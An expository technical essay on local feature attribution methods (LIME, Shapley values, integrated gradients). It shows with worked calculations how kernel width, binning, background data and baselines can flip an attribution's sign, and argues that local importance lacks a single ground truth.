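# Sign changes in local feature attributions and the lack of ground truth for local importance

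## What the sign of a local attribution says, and what could make it true

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of input values (features) and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has flu or the expected price of a house. A local feature attribution explains one such number by giving each feature a signed score. A positive score represents the claim that the feature raised the output, and a negative score represents the claim that the feature lowered it. Global importance scores instead describe a feature's weight across a whole data set.

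*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example that matches how many users think of attributions. A model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green, as symptoms that contributed to the prediction, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether to trust the prediction. This helps only if the colours are right, and it is not obvious what would make them right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one real number per feature. The definition does not specify what the number measures, and researchers have defined this in several ways.

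### Where the scores come from

LIME (Ribeiro et al.) needs only the model's outputs. It generates altered copies of the input, gives the most weight to those closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on these copies. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. A setting called the kernel width controls how fast a copy's weight falls with distance from the original input.

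The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution, the features are the players, and a feature's score is its average effect on the output when it is added to each possible set of the other features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this value. Anyone who uses a SHAP method must decide what the model's output is when some features are absent, usually by filling in their values from reference data.

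The gradient method in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) takes the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to each feature, so the sign shows whether the probability rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. Later variants multiply the derivative by the feature's value (gradient × input) or average it along a path from a reference input to the actual one (integrated gradients).

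The meaning of a sign also depends on which output it refers to. Baehrens and colleagues give one definition in which a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the positive class more probable, and another in which it means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less probable. For an input assigned to the positive class, the two definitions give the same effect opposite signs. Unlike the problem with the word "raised", this is only a matter of convention, and a careful label on the chart fixes it.

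### One linear model, three signs

Suppose we want to explain why the model f = 2a − b outputs 5 at a = 3, b = 1, in a data set where a averages 5 and b averages 0. Did feature a raise the output?

| Reading | Formula | Score of a | Score of b | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | w | +2 | −1 | What happens to the output if the feature goes up a little? |
| Additive term | w · x | +6 | −1 | How much of the sum comes from this feature? |
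| Difference from the average case | w · (x − mean) | −4 | −1 | How does this value move the output, compared with an average value? |

All three scores of a are correct. The slope is the coefficient. The additive terms, +6 and −1, sum to the output of 5. The differences, −4 and −1, sum to −5, which is this output minus the model's output of 10 for average values. The three scores of b happen to agree, so a user who looked only at b would not notice that there was a choice between them.

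Each reading has defenders. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats a feature's coefficient times its value as the feature's net contribution to the prediction, and the coefficient alone as the effect of changing the feature slightly. A drawback of the product, the book notes, is that a black pixel always scores zero, however large its coefficient, because its value is zero.

Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, call the product the most straightforward choice for a linear model but reject it because it depends on the feature's unit and origin. If the zero point of a moves by 4, so that 3 becomes −1, the model becomes 2a + 8 − b. Its predictions stay the same, but the additive term of a changes from +6 to −2. Converting a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit and refitting the same model can also change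 the term's sign, since −5 °C is 23 °F. Staniak and Biecek instead adopt the difference from the average, which stays at −4 under the shift.

Lundberg and Lee arrive at the same formula from the Shapley value, for a linear model with independent features. (Their corollary also sets the starting value to the model's intercept. That only works if the average terms cancel; in the example the intercept is 0 and the starting value has to be 10.)

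The additive term and the difference from the average both have the form w · (x − r), with different choices of the reference r. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a feature's contribution to the change from a baseline prediction as the canonical attribution for linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the usual requirements leave little freedom in the definition. The scores must sum to the difference from the baseline prediction, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and the attribution of a sum of models must be the sum of their attributions. Together, these requirements make the score of a in the example 2 · (3 − r), but they do not fix r. A reference of 0 gives +6 and a reference of 5 gives −4, with the sign changing at r = 3, the actual value of a.

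This matters when someone acts on the sign. Let f be a credit score and let a be the applicant's income. An explanation that compares her with the average applicant correctly gives income an attribution of −4, because she earns less than average. She would be wrong to conclude that a lower income would help, since each unit of income she loses lowers her credit score by two points. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes the general point that a positive attribution need not mean that increasing the feature increases the output.

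*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) makes the same distinction using a student's weighted average grade. Suppose a course counts for a third of the grade and the student gets 60 where the average is 75. The course's weight is positive, but its influence on her grade, relative to the other students, is −5 points. This is easy to understand for grades, but it becomes confusing when a chart shows a single bar labeled "importance".

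The sign can also mean different things in two versions of the same method. In the original LIME paper, the linear model runs on binary inputs that mark whether each word or image patch is present. If "absent" means "replaced by the average", the model in the example becomes 10 − 4 · (a present) − (b present), and the coefficient of a is −4. The R package live, which Staniak and Biecek present as an alternative implementation of LIME, fits its linear model to the original variables, so the coefficient of a is +2. Both linear models approximate the same model locally at the same point, and both fit it perfectly.

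### Why a sign can change

So far the model has been a straight line and nothing has been random. With a real model and real software, a user may explain what she takes to be the same case twice and see a feature's attribution go from positive to negative. That change could be any of three quite different events.

The sign of a score may be due to sampling noise. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in its explanations. Shapley values usually need sampling too, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, notes that the variance of Shapley values estimated from random orderings of the features is inversely proportional to the number of orderings. Noise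 is most likely to change the sign of scores near zero. If the exact score is +0.1 and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of runs give a negative score. Sixteen times as many samples reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 and the share of wrong signs to about 2%.

LIME gives distant samples little weight, which limits their effect on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to sampling noise for this reason, but their argument is incomplete. A narrow kernel also leaves few samples with substantial weight, and a regression on few effective points is noisy.

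The user may also have changed a setting, which changes what the score measures. The exact score then changes too, and drawing more samples will not restore the old one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate how scores can disagree without error, using a model that multiplies two features, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the reference (0, 0) split the output evenly, ½ and ½. With the reference (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the reference. Extending their example to the reference (2, 0) gives −½ and 1½. The first score is negative because the first feature now falls from 2 to 1, which lowers a product of positive numbers. In their scheme, a user of these methods has to specify, among other things, what the absence of a feature means, what the input is compared to, and which neighbourhood counts as local. LIME's kernel width sets this neighbourhood,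 although it appears in the software as a technical parameter with a default value.

The remaining possibility is that the model's behaviour really reverses. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on four measurements of 150 iris flowers to distinguish the species versicolor from setosa and virginica. They then computed slopes on a smooth approximation of the classifier. Setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones, so larger petals would make a setosa look more like a versicolor and a virginica less like one. The slope for petal size correctly has opposite signs for the two flowers.

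Those flowers are far apart, and the explanations are of two different predictions. But the turning point can also lie between two inputs that a user regards as the same case, such as two readings from one instrument. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes what happens when researchers test an explanation's stability by adding a little noise to an input near a decision boundary. The model's output changes sharply across the boundary, the explanation changes with it, and the researchers blame the explanation method. The sign can even reverse for a single unchanged input. A narrow LIME neighbourhood covers only one side of the turning point and a wide one covers both, so changing the kernel width can change the sign even though each fit fairly summarises its own region.

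In all these cases, the user sees a bar that pointed right and now points left. The usual chart does not show an error margin, the reference, the neighbourhood, or how the model behaves at nearby inputs, so she needs further tests to tell the cases apart. If the sign varies when she repeats the run with new random seeds and all other settings fixed, noise is enough to explain the change. If the sign is stable under each of two settings but differs between them, the settings measure different quantities. To find a real reversal, she can hold the settings fixed, move the input in small steps and watch the model's output. The cases can also occur together, because a narrower kernel makes the attribution both more local and noisier.

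### True of the model, or true of the world

The sign of a local attribution can only be wrong relative to some standard. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two possible standards. One is the process that produced the data, in which certain features are responsible for the label. The other is the behaviour of the model, whatever it has learned. They choose the model, even where it relies on spurious correlations, and Rahnama does the same.

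The LIME paper describes a text classifier that separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen test data. It relies partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. An explanation that gives "Posting" a positive score for atheism is true of the model, but the reader learns nothing about atheism from it. Ribeiro and colleagues rightly count this as a success of their method, because it exposed a classifier that nobody should trust.

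The sign can differ between the two standards. Baehrens and colleagues start with the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for the true distribution of the data, and then turn to the learned one because the true distribution is unknown. In their one-dimensional example with two clusters of points, the learned classifier is a support vector machine, whose raw score here approaches zero far from the data. Beyond the outer edge of either cluster, the slope of that score has the wrong sign. Moving further out on the positive side lowers the score even though the evidence for the positive class has not weakened, so a negative attribution there is faithful to the score but misleading about the class.

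Rahnama works through a case close to the example above. He draws a thousand points from the rule Y = 2x₀ − x₁, with some noise, and trains a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities) on them. Someone who takes the generating rule as the truth will use its derivative, which is [2, −1] at every point (he prints [1, −1], which has the same signs). Someone who takes the model as the truth can use either its weights, which are also the same at every point, or its additive terms, which vary with the input and change sign wherever a feature does. Researchers have built benchmarks on each of these, so specialists have not agreed on one ground truth even for a model that is easy to interpret. Rahnama prefers the additive terms because a local truth should differ between inputs. That is reasonable, but the additive terms depend on where zero is set, which is why Staniak and Biecek dropped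 them.

With real data and a complex model, a feature's effect is also hard to measure in practice. The natural method is to remove the feature and see how the output changes, but most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the experimenter has to fill it with something else. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the replacement may create artefacts or an input unlike anything in the training data. The measured effect is then partly due to the replacement.

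*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) states that explanation tasks, unlike prediction tasks, have no ground truth for the correct answer. Rahnama explains that, ideally, we would compare each explanation with the true importance scores for that input. But if we could extract those scores from a black box, he argues, it would not be a black box, and we would not need an explanation method.

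The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a ready-made set of correct attributions exists, but it doesn't rule out checking an attribution by querying the model. Even if the model is opaque, anyone can raise a from 3 to 3.01, run the model again and see whether the output rises or falls, which settles the sign of the slope over that step. A Shapley value is also a definite number once the user has fixed the reference data and the treatment of absent features. Computing it exactly for 20 features takes about a million feature sets, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey place the limit of feasibility. Below that limit the exact value can be computed, and estimation methods are still useful because they need less computation.

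An exact value can check the estimate, though, and catch a sign that is wrong because of sampling noise. It cannot show that the reference was the right one. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. Opacity is therefore only part of the problem. In f = 2a − b, both coefficients are visible, but the sign of a's attribution still depends on whether the user wants to know about a small increase in a or about a comparison with the average.

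## Calculations for LIME: how kernel width and bins reverse a sign

For simple models, we can calculate LIME's coefficients by hand. This removes sampling noise, so any remaining sign change comes from the settings. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients for the tabular version of LIME, staying close to the standard software.

### What Tabular LIME computes

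Tabular LIME explains a prediction in five steps. The defaults below are the ones that Garreau and von Luxburg report.

1. It cuts each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins, with the quartiles as boundaries.
2. It creates 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature it picks a bin at random, with equal probability for every bin, and then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin. The mean and standard deviation come from the training data in that bin.
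3. It turns each artificial input into a row of ones and zeros. A feature gets a 1 if its value lies in the same bin as in the explained input, and a 0 otherwise.
4. It gives each artificial input the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros in its row and ν is the kernel width. The default width is √(0.75d) for a model with d features.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the ones and zeros, and reports the coefficients. The fit includes a ridge penalty of strength 1, which pulls coefficients towards zero.

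Because LIME codes bin membership as ones and zeros, a coefficient describes the effect of being in this bin rather than another, not the effect of a small increase in the feature. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, a random forest predicts house prices in Boston, and LIME gives a positive score to a low value of LSTAT, a measure of the lower-status population, even though the predicted price presumably falls as LSTAT rises.

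The weights also measure distance oddly, by counting the features in which an artificial input falls outside the explained input's bin. An artificial input just across a bin boundary counts as distant, while one at the opposite end of the same bin counts as close. With the default width, the weights fall only slowly as distance grows. If an artificial input falls outside the explained input's bin in every feature, then k = d and its weight is exp(−1/1.5), or about 0.51, regardless of the number of features. The least similar samples therefore count about half as much as the most similar ones, so the weighting is only loosely local.

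### A difference between two averages

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the coefficients settle close to fixed values. They assume that the model's outputs stay within finite bounds, that the explained input lies inside the range of the bins, and that the fit has no ridge penalty. With p bins per feature, the coefficient of feature j settles at

β_j = c^(−d) · [ p²c²/(pc − 1) · E(π z_j f) − pc/(pc − 1) · E(π f) ],

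where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²)). Here f is the black box's output for an artificial input, π is that input's weight, z_j is its 1 or 0 for feature j, and E is the average over all artificial inputs.

A few lines of algebra reduce this to something much simpler:

β_j = (weighted average output when feature j is in the explained input's bin) − (weighted average output when it is in any other bin).

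The reduction works because LIME draws every feature independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature. Inside each average, feature j contributes the same factor to every weight, so that factor cancels. The kernel width then matters only through the other features, because it determines how heavily artificial inputs are weighted when those features have changed.

If a model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one feature each, the other features add the same amount to both averages, and the kernel width drops out of the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg point this out for linear models, and the same algebra extends it to every additive model. With the default weights and enough samples, the kernel width can therefore reverse a sign only if features interact.

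### A reversal with two features

The numbers in this illustrative example come from the formula. A model predicts a field's yield from whether the farmer used fertiliser and whether the soil is wet. Without fertiliser, the prediction is 0. Fertiliser adds 1 on wet soil and subtracts 2 on dry soil. Half the fields in the data are fertilised and half are wet, so each feature behaves like a feature with two bins. We want to explain the prediction for a fertilised field with wet soil.

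Let w = exp(−1/(2ν²)) be the weight of an artificial field that differs from ours in one feature. Among the fertilised artificial fields, half are wet, with output 1 and weight 1, and half are dry, with output −2 and weight w. Their weighted average is (1 − 2w)/(1 + w). The unfertilised fields all have output 0, so this average is also the fertiliser's coefficient.

| Kernel width ν | w | Coefficient with 2 bins | Coefficient with 4 bins |
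|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | +0.64 | +0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | +0.21 | −0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 1.22 (default) | 0.72 | −0.25 | −1.05 |
| very large | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

This field is wet, and removing the fertiliser lowers its predicted yield from 1 to 0. At the default width, however, LIME gives the fertiliser a negative attribution, so a farmer who took the sign as advice would remove the fertiliser and lower the predicted yield. At a width of 0.7, the fertiliser's attribution for the same model and field is positive, and she would correctly keep it.

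The negative coefficient still correctly describes how fertilised fields compare with unfertilised ones when a substantial share of the fields are dry.

The last column of the table is for four bins per feature, where only the explained field's own bins count as "fertilised" and "wet". Three quarters of the artificial fertilised fields are then dry, the coefficient becomes (1 − 6w)/(1 + 3w), and the sign changes at a width of 0.53 instead of 0.85. Widths between 0.53 and 0.85 therefore give a positive coefficient with two bins but a negative one with four.

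Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal with real data. They trained a kernel regressor, which predicts from similarity to training examples, on a data set of wines. They then ran LIME 100 times with 1,000 samples each and plotted the coefficients of the first four features against LIME's kernel width. The third feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They find this worrying because such a coefficient can be large enough to appear among the top features that a user sees. Apart from noise, an additive model could not produce such a reversal, so the regressor presumably combines the features somewhat as the invented example combines fertiliser and soil. Unlike in that example, nobody can say what the third feature really did for this wine.

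### What happens at very small widths

Garreau and von Luxburg's claim that every coefficient goes to zero as the width goes to zero does not follow from their formula, although their wine plots show this happening. For linear models the formula does not contain the width, so a coefficient that is 3 at a large width is still 3 at a tiny one. In the fertiliser example, the formula's coefficient tends to +1 at small widths, which is the effect of the fertiliser on a wet field.

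The conflict arises because the formula omits the ridge penalty, while the experiments use the software's default penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that the penalty starts to matter at small widths, because the weights are then close to zero while the penalty stays the same size. In the fertiliser example, with 5,000 samples and a penalty that doesn't apply to the intercept, the penalty multiplies the large-sample coefficient by roughly 1250w/(1250w + 1). At a width of 0.7 this factor is 0.998, so the penalty makes no practical difference. The factor falls to one half near a width of 0.265, and at 0.2 the coefficient is about 0.005 instead of 1.

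So the vanishing coefficients result from the penalty and the limited number of samples. The factor is always positive, so in this example the penalty can shrink a coefficient to almost zero but cannot reverse its sign. With more features, coefficients start to vanish much earlier. For ten features, four bins and a width of 0.5, the same calculation shows that the penalty leaves only about 3% of a coefficient.

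The problem is worse for images, where the features are patches of the picture. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) considers an image with 20 patches at the default width of 0.25. (Its weight is exp(−k/σ²), without the 2, so its widths are not directly comparable with ν.) A typical sample keeps half the patches and has a weight of about 10^(−70). A sample that loses one patch has a weight of about 10^(−7), and only about two in 100,000 samples keep at least 19 patches. The penalty therefore dominates the fit, and the coefficients come out close to zero. A user may conclude that no patch matters, even though the fit barely reflects the model's local behaviour.

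### Reversals without interaction

The rule that kernel width does not affect explanations of additive models depends on how LIME measures distance. An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied a simplified LIME that uses bins to assign the ones and zeros but bases the weights on the ordinary distance between two points. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are then proportional to the slopes, but a poor choice of parameters can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

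Their formula also allows the sign to change. Take the model f = x with training data from a standard normal distribution, four bins, and an input of 0.6. The input is near the upper edge of its bin, which runs from 0 to 0.67. At a kernel width of 0.5, the weighted samples centre on 0.48. Samples inside the bin then have lower values, on average, than samples outside it, and the coefficient is −0.25. At a width of 2, the weighted samples centre on 0.12, those inside the bin have higher values on average than the rest, and the coefficient is +0.29. The sign changes near a width of 0.88. The model has a single feature and a slope of +1 everywhere, so the negative sign is purely an artefact of where the input sits in its bin.

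Without bins, changing the kernel width can reverse the sign if the model is curved, but not if it is linear. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* simulates a target that rises and falls with one feature like a sine wave, trains a random forest on it, and explains one prediction with LIME on the original feature values. With a kernel width of 0.08, the slope is −4.5 and the fitted line follows the forest's predictions around the input. With a width of 2, the slope is +0.64 on average and the line follows the overall trend across the data. Most people would agree that the negative sign is the better local description, but they can see this only because the example has one relevant feature and can be plotted.

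### How the bins choose the sign

For a linear model with slope λ for feature j, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficient under the default weights is

β_j = λ · (mean of feature j in the explained input's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

The means are taken over the artificial values from step 2, but the examples below use the means of the training data in each bin. The two agree for evenly spread data but can differ somewhat for skewed data, so the numbers for skewed data are illustrations, not the software's exact output.

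Suppose the slope is +1 and the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Four bins have means −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of 0.1 lies in the bin with mean 2.5, and the other means average −0.83, so its coefficient is the difference, +3.33. An input of −0.1 gets −3.33. The model's outputs for these two inputs differ by only 0.2, and its slope is the same at both, but their explanations have opposite signs. An input of 4.9 gets the same coefficient as 0.1 because LIME uses only the bin, not the position within it.

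With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and both 0.1 and −0.1 fall into the middle bin. The other four means also average zero, so the coefficient is zero for both inputs, whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by running LIME 100 times on a linear model with ten features and an input near the centre of the data. The features had clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five. In the five-bin case, the sign on the chart depends only on sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg reasonably think a change of bins should not be able to wipe out a meaningful feature.

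With skewed data, changing the bins can reverse the sign for a single input. Suppose the four bins have means 1, 2, 3 and 10, the slope is again +1, and the input lies in the bin with mean 3. The other means average 4.33, so the coefficient is −1.33. If we merge neighbouring pairs of bins, the two new bins have means 1.5 and 6.5. The input now lies in the upper bin, and its coefficient is +5.

When bins hold equal shares of the data, their means average to the overall mean, so the sign of a feature's score depends on whether the mean of the input's own bin is above or below the overall mean. Suppose the feature has a positive slope. With only two bins, the upper one always has the higher mean, so the score is positive whenever the feature's value is above the median. With very narrow bins, the score is positive whenever the value is above the mean. Mean income, for example, is well above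 median income. Someone who earns more than the median but less than the mean would see her income count in her favour with two bins and against her with many, even if the model always rewards higher income.

In both cases LIME compares the feature with a typical value, much like the difference from the average that Staniak and Biecek prefer. Which values count as typical depends on the number of bins.

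Kopper strongly recommends running LIME without bins for numerical features, and Garreau and von Luxburg mention this as an option for users who care about the exact value. When Kopper ran LIME without bins on a linear model with slopes of 4, −3 and 5, it recovered values close to these unless the kernel width was too small. Switching off the bins therefore removes the artefacts described in this section for linear models, but curvature in a single feature is then enough for the width to reverse a sign, as with the sine wave.

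### Widening the neighbourhood

Garreau and von Luxburg advise users to choose a large kernel width to avoid the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and they consider the default satisfactory for this reason. A large width does make the sign stable. When the width is very large, all weights equal 1, and the coefficient of feature j is the unweighted average output inside its bin minus that outside it.

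However, this number depends on the explained input only through the bin of feature j. In the fertiliser example it is −0.5 for every fertilised field, wet or dry. This stable sign describes the fertiliser's average effect over all fields, which is useful to know, but the chart is presented as explaining one prediction. For the wet field, it is also the wrong sign for deciding whether to fertilise.

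Kopper looked for the smallest kernel width at which the coefficients are stable. In one simulation, a feature had a true slope of 5 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. Without bins, LIME came close to the true local slope for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. At smaller widths the coefficients varied wildly, and at larger widths LIME returned roughly the average slope of 2.5. When Kopper gave a feature three slopes (−4, 3 and −3), the range of good widths became much narrower.

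The compromise was much harder to find in real data. Kopper explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle hires in Washington and recorded which three features LIME selected at each width. For a few of the days, a range of widths seemed to give a selection that was both stable and local. For many others, the selection went straight from unstable to global as the width grew, so there may be no width that is both local and stable. Even where such a range appeared, stability doesn't show that the selection was correct, because nobody knows the right answer for those days.

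### Changing the sampling: GLIME

Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability to sampling broadly and then giving most samples a tiny weight. Their framework, GLIME, draws samples near the input, so they can all have equal weight. Only some versions of GLIME address the kernel width.

GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch of an image with a probability that depends on the kernel width. In the fertiliser example, it keeps each feature with probability 1/(1 + w), which is 74% at a width of 0.7 and 58% at the default. Tan and colleagues prove that its results converge to the same limit as LIME's, and that far fewer samples are sufficient than in their guarantee for LIME. This doesn't prove that LIME needs so many samples, but their experiments suggest that it needs more than GLIME. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they compared the 20 highest-scoring patches across ten random seeds. At the default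 width, LIME's overlap (shared patches as a fraction of all patches in either list) was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400.

But because GLIME-Binomial has the same limit as LIME, with the same linear fit it would also give the fertiliser a positive sign at a width of 0.7 and a negative one at 1.22. It would give these signs more reliably because it reduces noise. The experiment measured the overlap of top-ranked patches, so it does not show directly how often signs agree.

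GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the input itself, so it needs neither bins nor a reference for missing patches. The user must still choose the spread σ of the noise, and this choice can reverse a sign just as the kernel width can. Consider the model f(x) = x³ − x at x = 0, where the slope is −1. Without a penalty, GLIME-Gauss gives the average slope over the noise, which is 3σ² − 1. This is −0.25 for σ = 0.5 and +0.47 for σ = 0.7. Tan and colleagues present the choice as a benefit, because users can match the sampling to the neighbourhood they care about. That seems right for users who know which neighbourhood that is, but even they have to work out which σ suits it. In their experiments, explanations fit best at a radius larger than σ, and the best radius also depended on the shape of the noise.

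### Dropping features with unstable signs: LINEX

In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that a bank should not advise one applicant to raise her salary and a very similar applicant to lower his. Their method, LINEX, favours features whose effect keeps the same sign near the input.

LINEX splits the neighbourhood into several sets of samples, called environments, and gives each its own linear model. The explanation is the sum of these models. LINEX adjusts each model in turn so that the sum fits that model's environment, while keeping every coefficient between −γ and γ. Suppose γ is 3 and two environments, fitted separately, would give a feature the coefficients +3 and −1. The adjustments raise the first model's coefficient to +3 and lower the second's to −3, so the feature's score is zero. If the separate coefficients were +3 and +1 instead,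 the adjusted ones would be +3 and −2, and the score would be +1. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two environments with independent features and a loose enough limit on the total size of the coefficients, the score is zero when the separate coefficients have opposite signs and equals the one closer to zero when they have the same sign.

LINEX and LIME were compared on how consistently a feature keeps its sign among neighbouring examples, on a scale from 0 (evenly split signs) to 1 (full agreement). On the iris data, LINEX scored 0.80 and LIME 0.65, averaged over five kernel widths. Part of the gain comes from using two sets of samples, because averaging LIME's explanations over the same two sets gave 0.70. On a medical expenditure survey, LIME already scored 0.98, and LINEX did no better.

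These scores compare different inputs, so they do not show whether LINEX protects against a change of kernel width. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the two environments in the experiments are random resamples of one neighbourhood with one kernel width. If the resamples are large, both give nearly the same coefficient. LINEX will then report whichever sign that width produces, and a user who picks another width may get the opposite one. Resampling reveals signs that are unstable because there are few samples (the iris neighbourhoods had between 10 and 50). To reveal a sign that depends on the width, the environments would have to cover different regions or use different widths. The method permits this, but these experiments did not try it.

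A score of zero can also mislead. If a feature pushes the output strongly up on one side of the input and strongly down on the other, a zero makes it look irrelevant when it matters a great deal. This may be acceptable for someone who wants safe advice, since no single direction is safe there, but it is less acceptable for someone who wants to know what the model is doing. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that near the boundary between two classes their method may ignore features to which the model is sensitive.

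The LINEX paper also reports a trial at a large financial institution, where LINEX explained why a model had flagged invoices as fraudulent. The institution's experts found that the attributions made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, especially in their signs. For example, a low score on a country perception index means high risk, and LINEX mostly gave this feature a negative coefficient, while LIME often gave it a positive one. This is encouraging for LINEX, but the experts judged the signs by what they know about fraud, which may differ from what the model learned. The model was right about 91% of the time, and it may well have learned the wrong direction for this feature on some invoices. LIME's positive sign would be faithful to the model in those cases.

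## Calculations for Shapley values: how the comparison data reverse a sign

Computing Shapley values requires deciding what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. This decision can reverse a sign just as LIME's settings can, although Shapley values need no bins or kernel width. The examples below again use exact values, so sampling noise does not affect them.

### The formula and the value function

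Suppose someone reveals the features of an input one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the model's output at the step that reveals feature i. For d features, it equals

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. The function v, called the value function, gives the model's output when only the features in a set are known. With two features there are only two possible orders, and the formula becomes

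φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

where ∅ means that no feature is known.

Sarpong and Commey describe three common ways to define v:

- The single-reference rule fills in absent features from one fixed input, the reference or baseline.
- The interventional (or marginal) rule fills them in from background data, whatever the values of the known features, and averages the outputs.
- The conditional rule averages the model's outputs over cases whose known features match the input.

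KernelSHAP, a sampling method that works for any model, uses the interventional rule by default. TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for tree ensembles, offers both the interventional rule and one that estimates conditional averages from how the training data passed through the trees. The two rules give different scores when features are correlated, so a TreeSHAP user can change the scores by changing only the rule.

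Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only his formula meets four requirements. The scores must sum to the total change in v, interchangeable features must score the same, a feature that never changes v must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions must be the sums of the scores. People often cite this result in favour of SHAP, but it takes v as given. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, note that the requirements still hold if the value function changes. Both sets of scores in each Shapley reversal below therefore meet all four requirements, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either sign.

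### Moving the reference

For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value under the interventional rule is its weight times its difference from the average, w · (x − mean), as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states. Suppose the model's predicted risk rises by 0.02 per year of age, and we want to explain its prediction for a 40-year-old. The Shapley value for age is 0.02 × (40 − 38) = +0.04 if the average age in the background data is 38, but 0.02 × (40 − 45) = −0.10 if the average is 45.

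Both scores are correct, but the analyst may not realise that she has chosen between them. If she uses the first few hundred rows of a file as background data to save computing time, the order of the rows can determine the sign.

Replacing the background data with their average can also reverse a sign if the model is nonlinear. For example, the model f(x) = x² outputs 1 at x = 1. If the background values are 0, 0, 0 and 3, their average is 0.75, where the model outputs 0.56. Using this average as the single reference gives x a score of 1 − 0.56 = +0.44. The interventional rule instead subtracts the average of the four background outputs, 2.25, which gives a score of −1.25.

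The sign can even depend on the background values of a different feature. In the fertiliser example from the previous section, fertiliser adds 1 to the predicted yield on wet soil and subtracts 2 on dry soil, and we explain a fertilised, wet field. Suppose half the background fields are fertilised and, independently, half are wet. Then v is −0.25 with nothing known, −0.5 with the fertiliser known, 0.5 with the soil known and 1 with both known. The fertiliser scores ½(−0.25) + ½(0.5) = +0.125. If only a fifth of the background fields are wet and half are still fertilised, the fertiliser scores −0.10 for the same field and model.

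### The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use a single baseline x′ and move from it to the input x in a straight line. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the change in the feature times its average slope along the line. In the age illustration the slope is 0.02 everywhere, so a baseline of 38 years gives +0.04 and a baseline of 45 gives −0.10, exactly as before.

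An all-zero baseline is common. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, object to it with the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but the feature would get a score of zero because its value equals the baseline.

We can extend their example to reverse a sign. Suppose blood sugar g contributes (g − 5)² to the predicted risk, and a patient has a low level of 3, which contributes 4. A baseline of 5 contributes 0, so her blood sugar scores +4. A baseline of 0 contributes 25, so her blood sugar scores −21. With the zero baseline, her dangerous level appears on the chart to lower her risk, because it is compared with an even more dangerous one.

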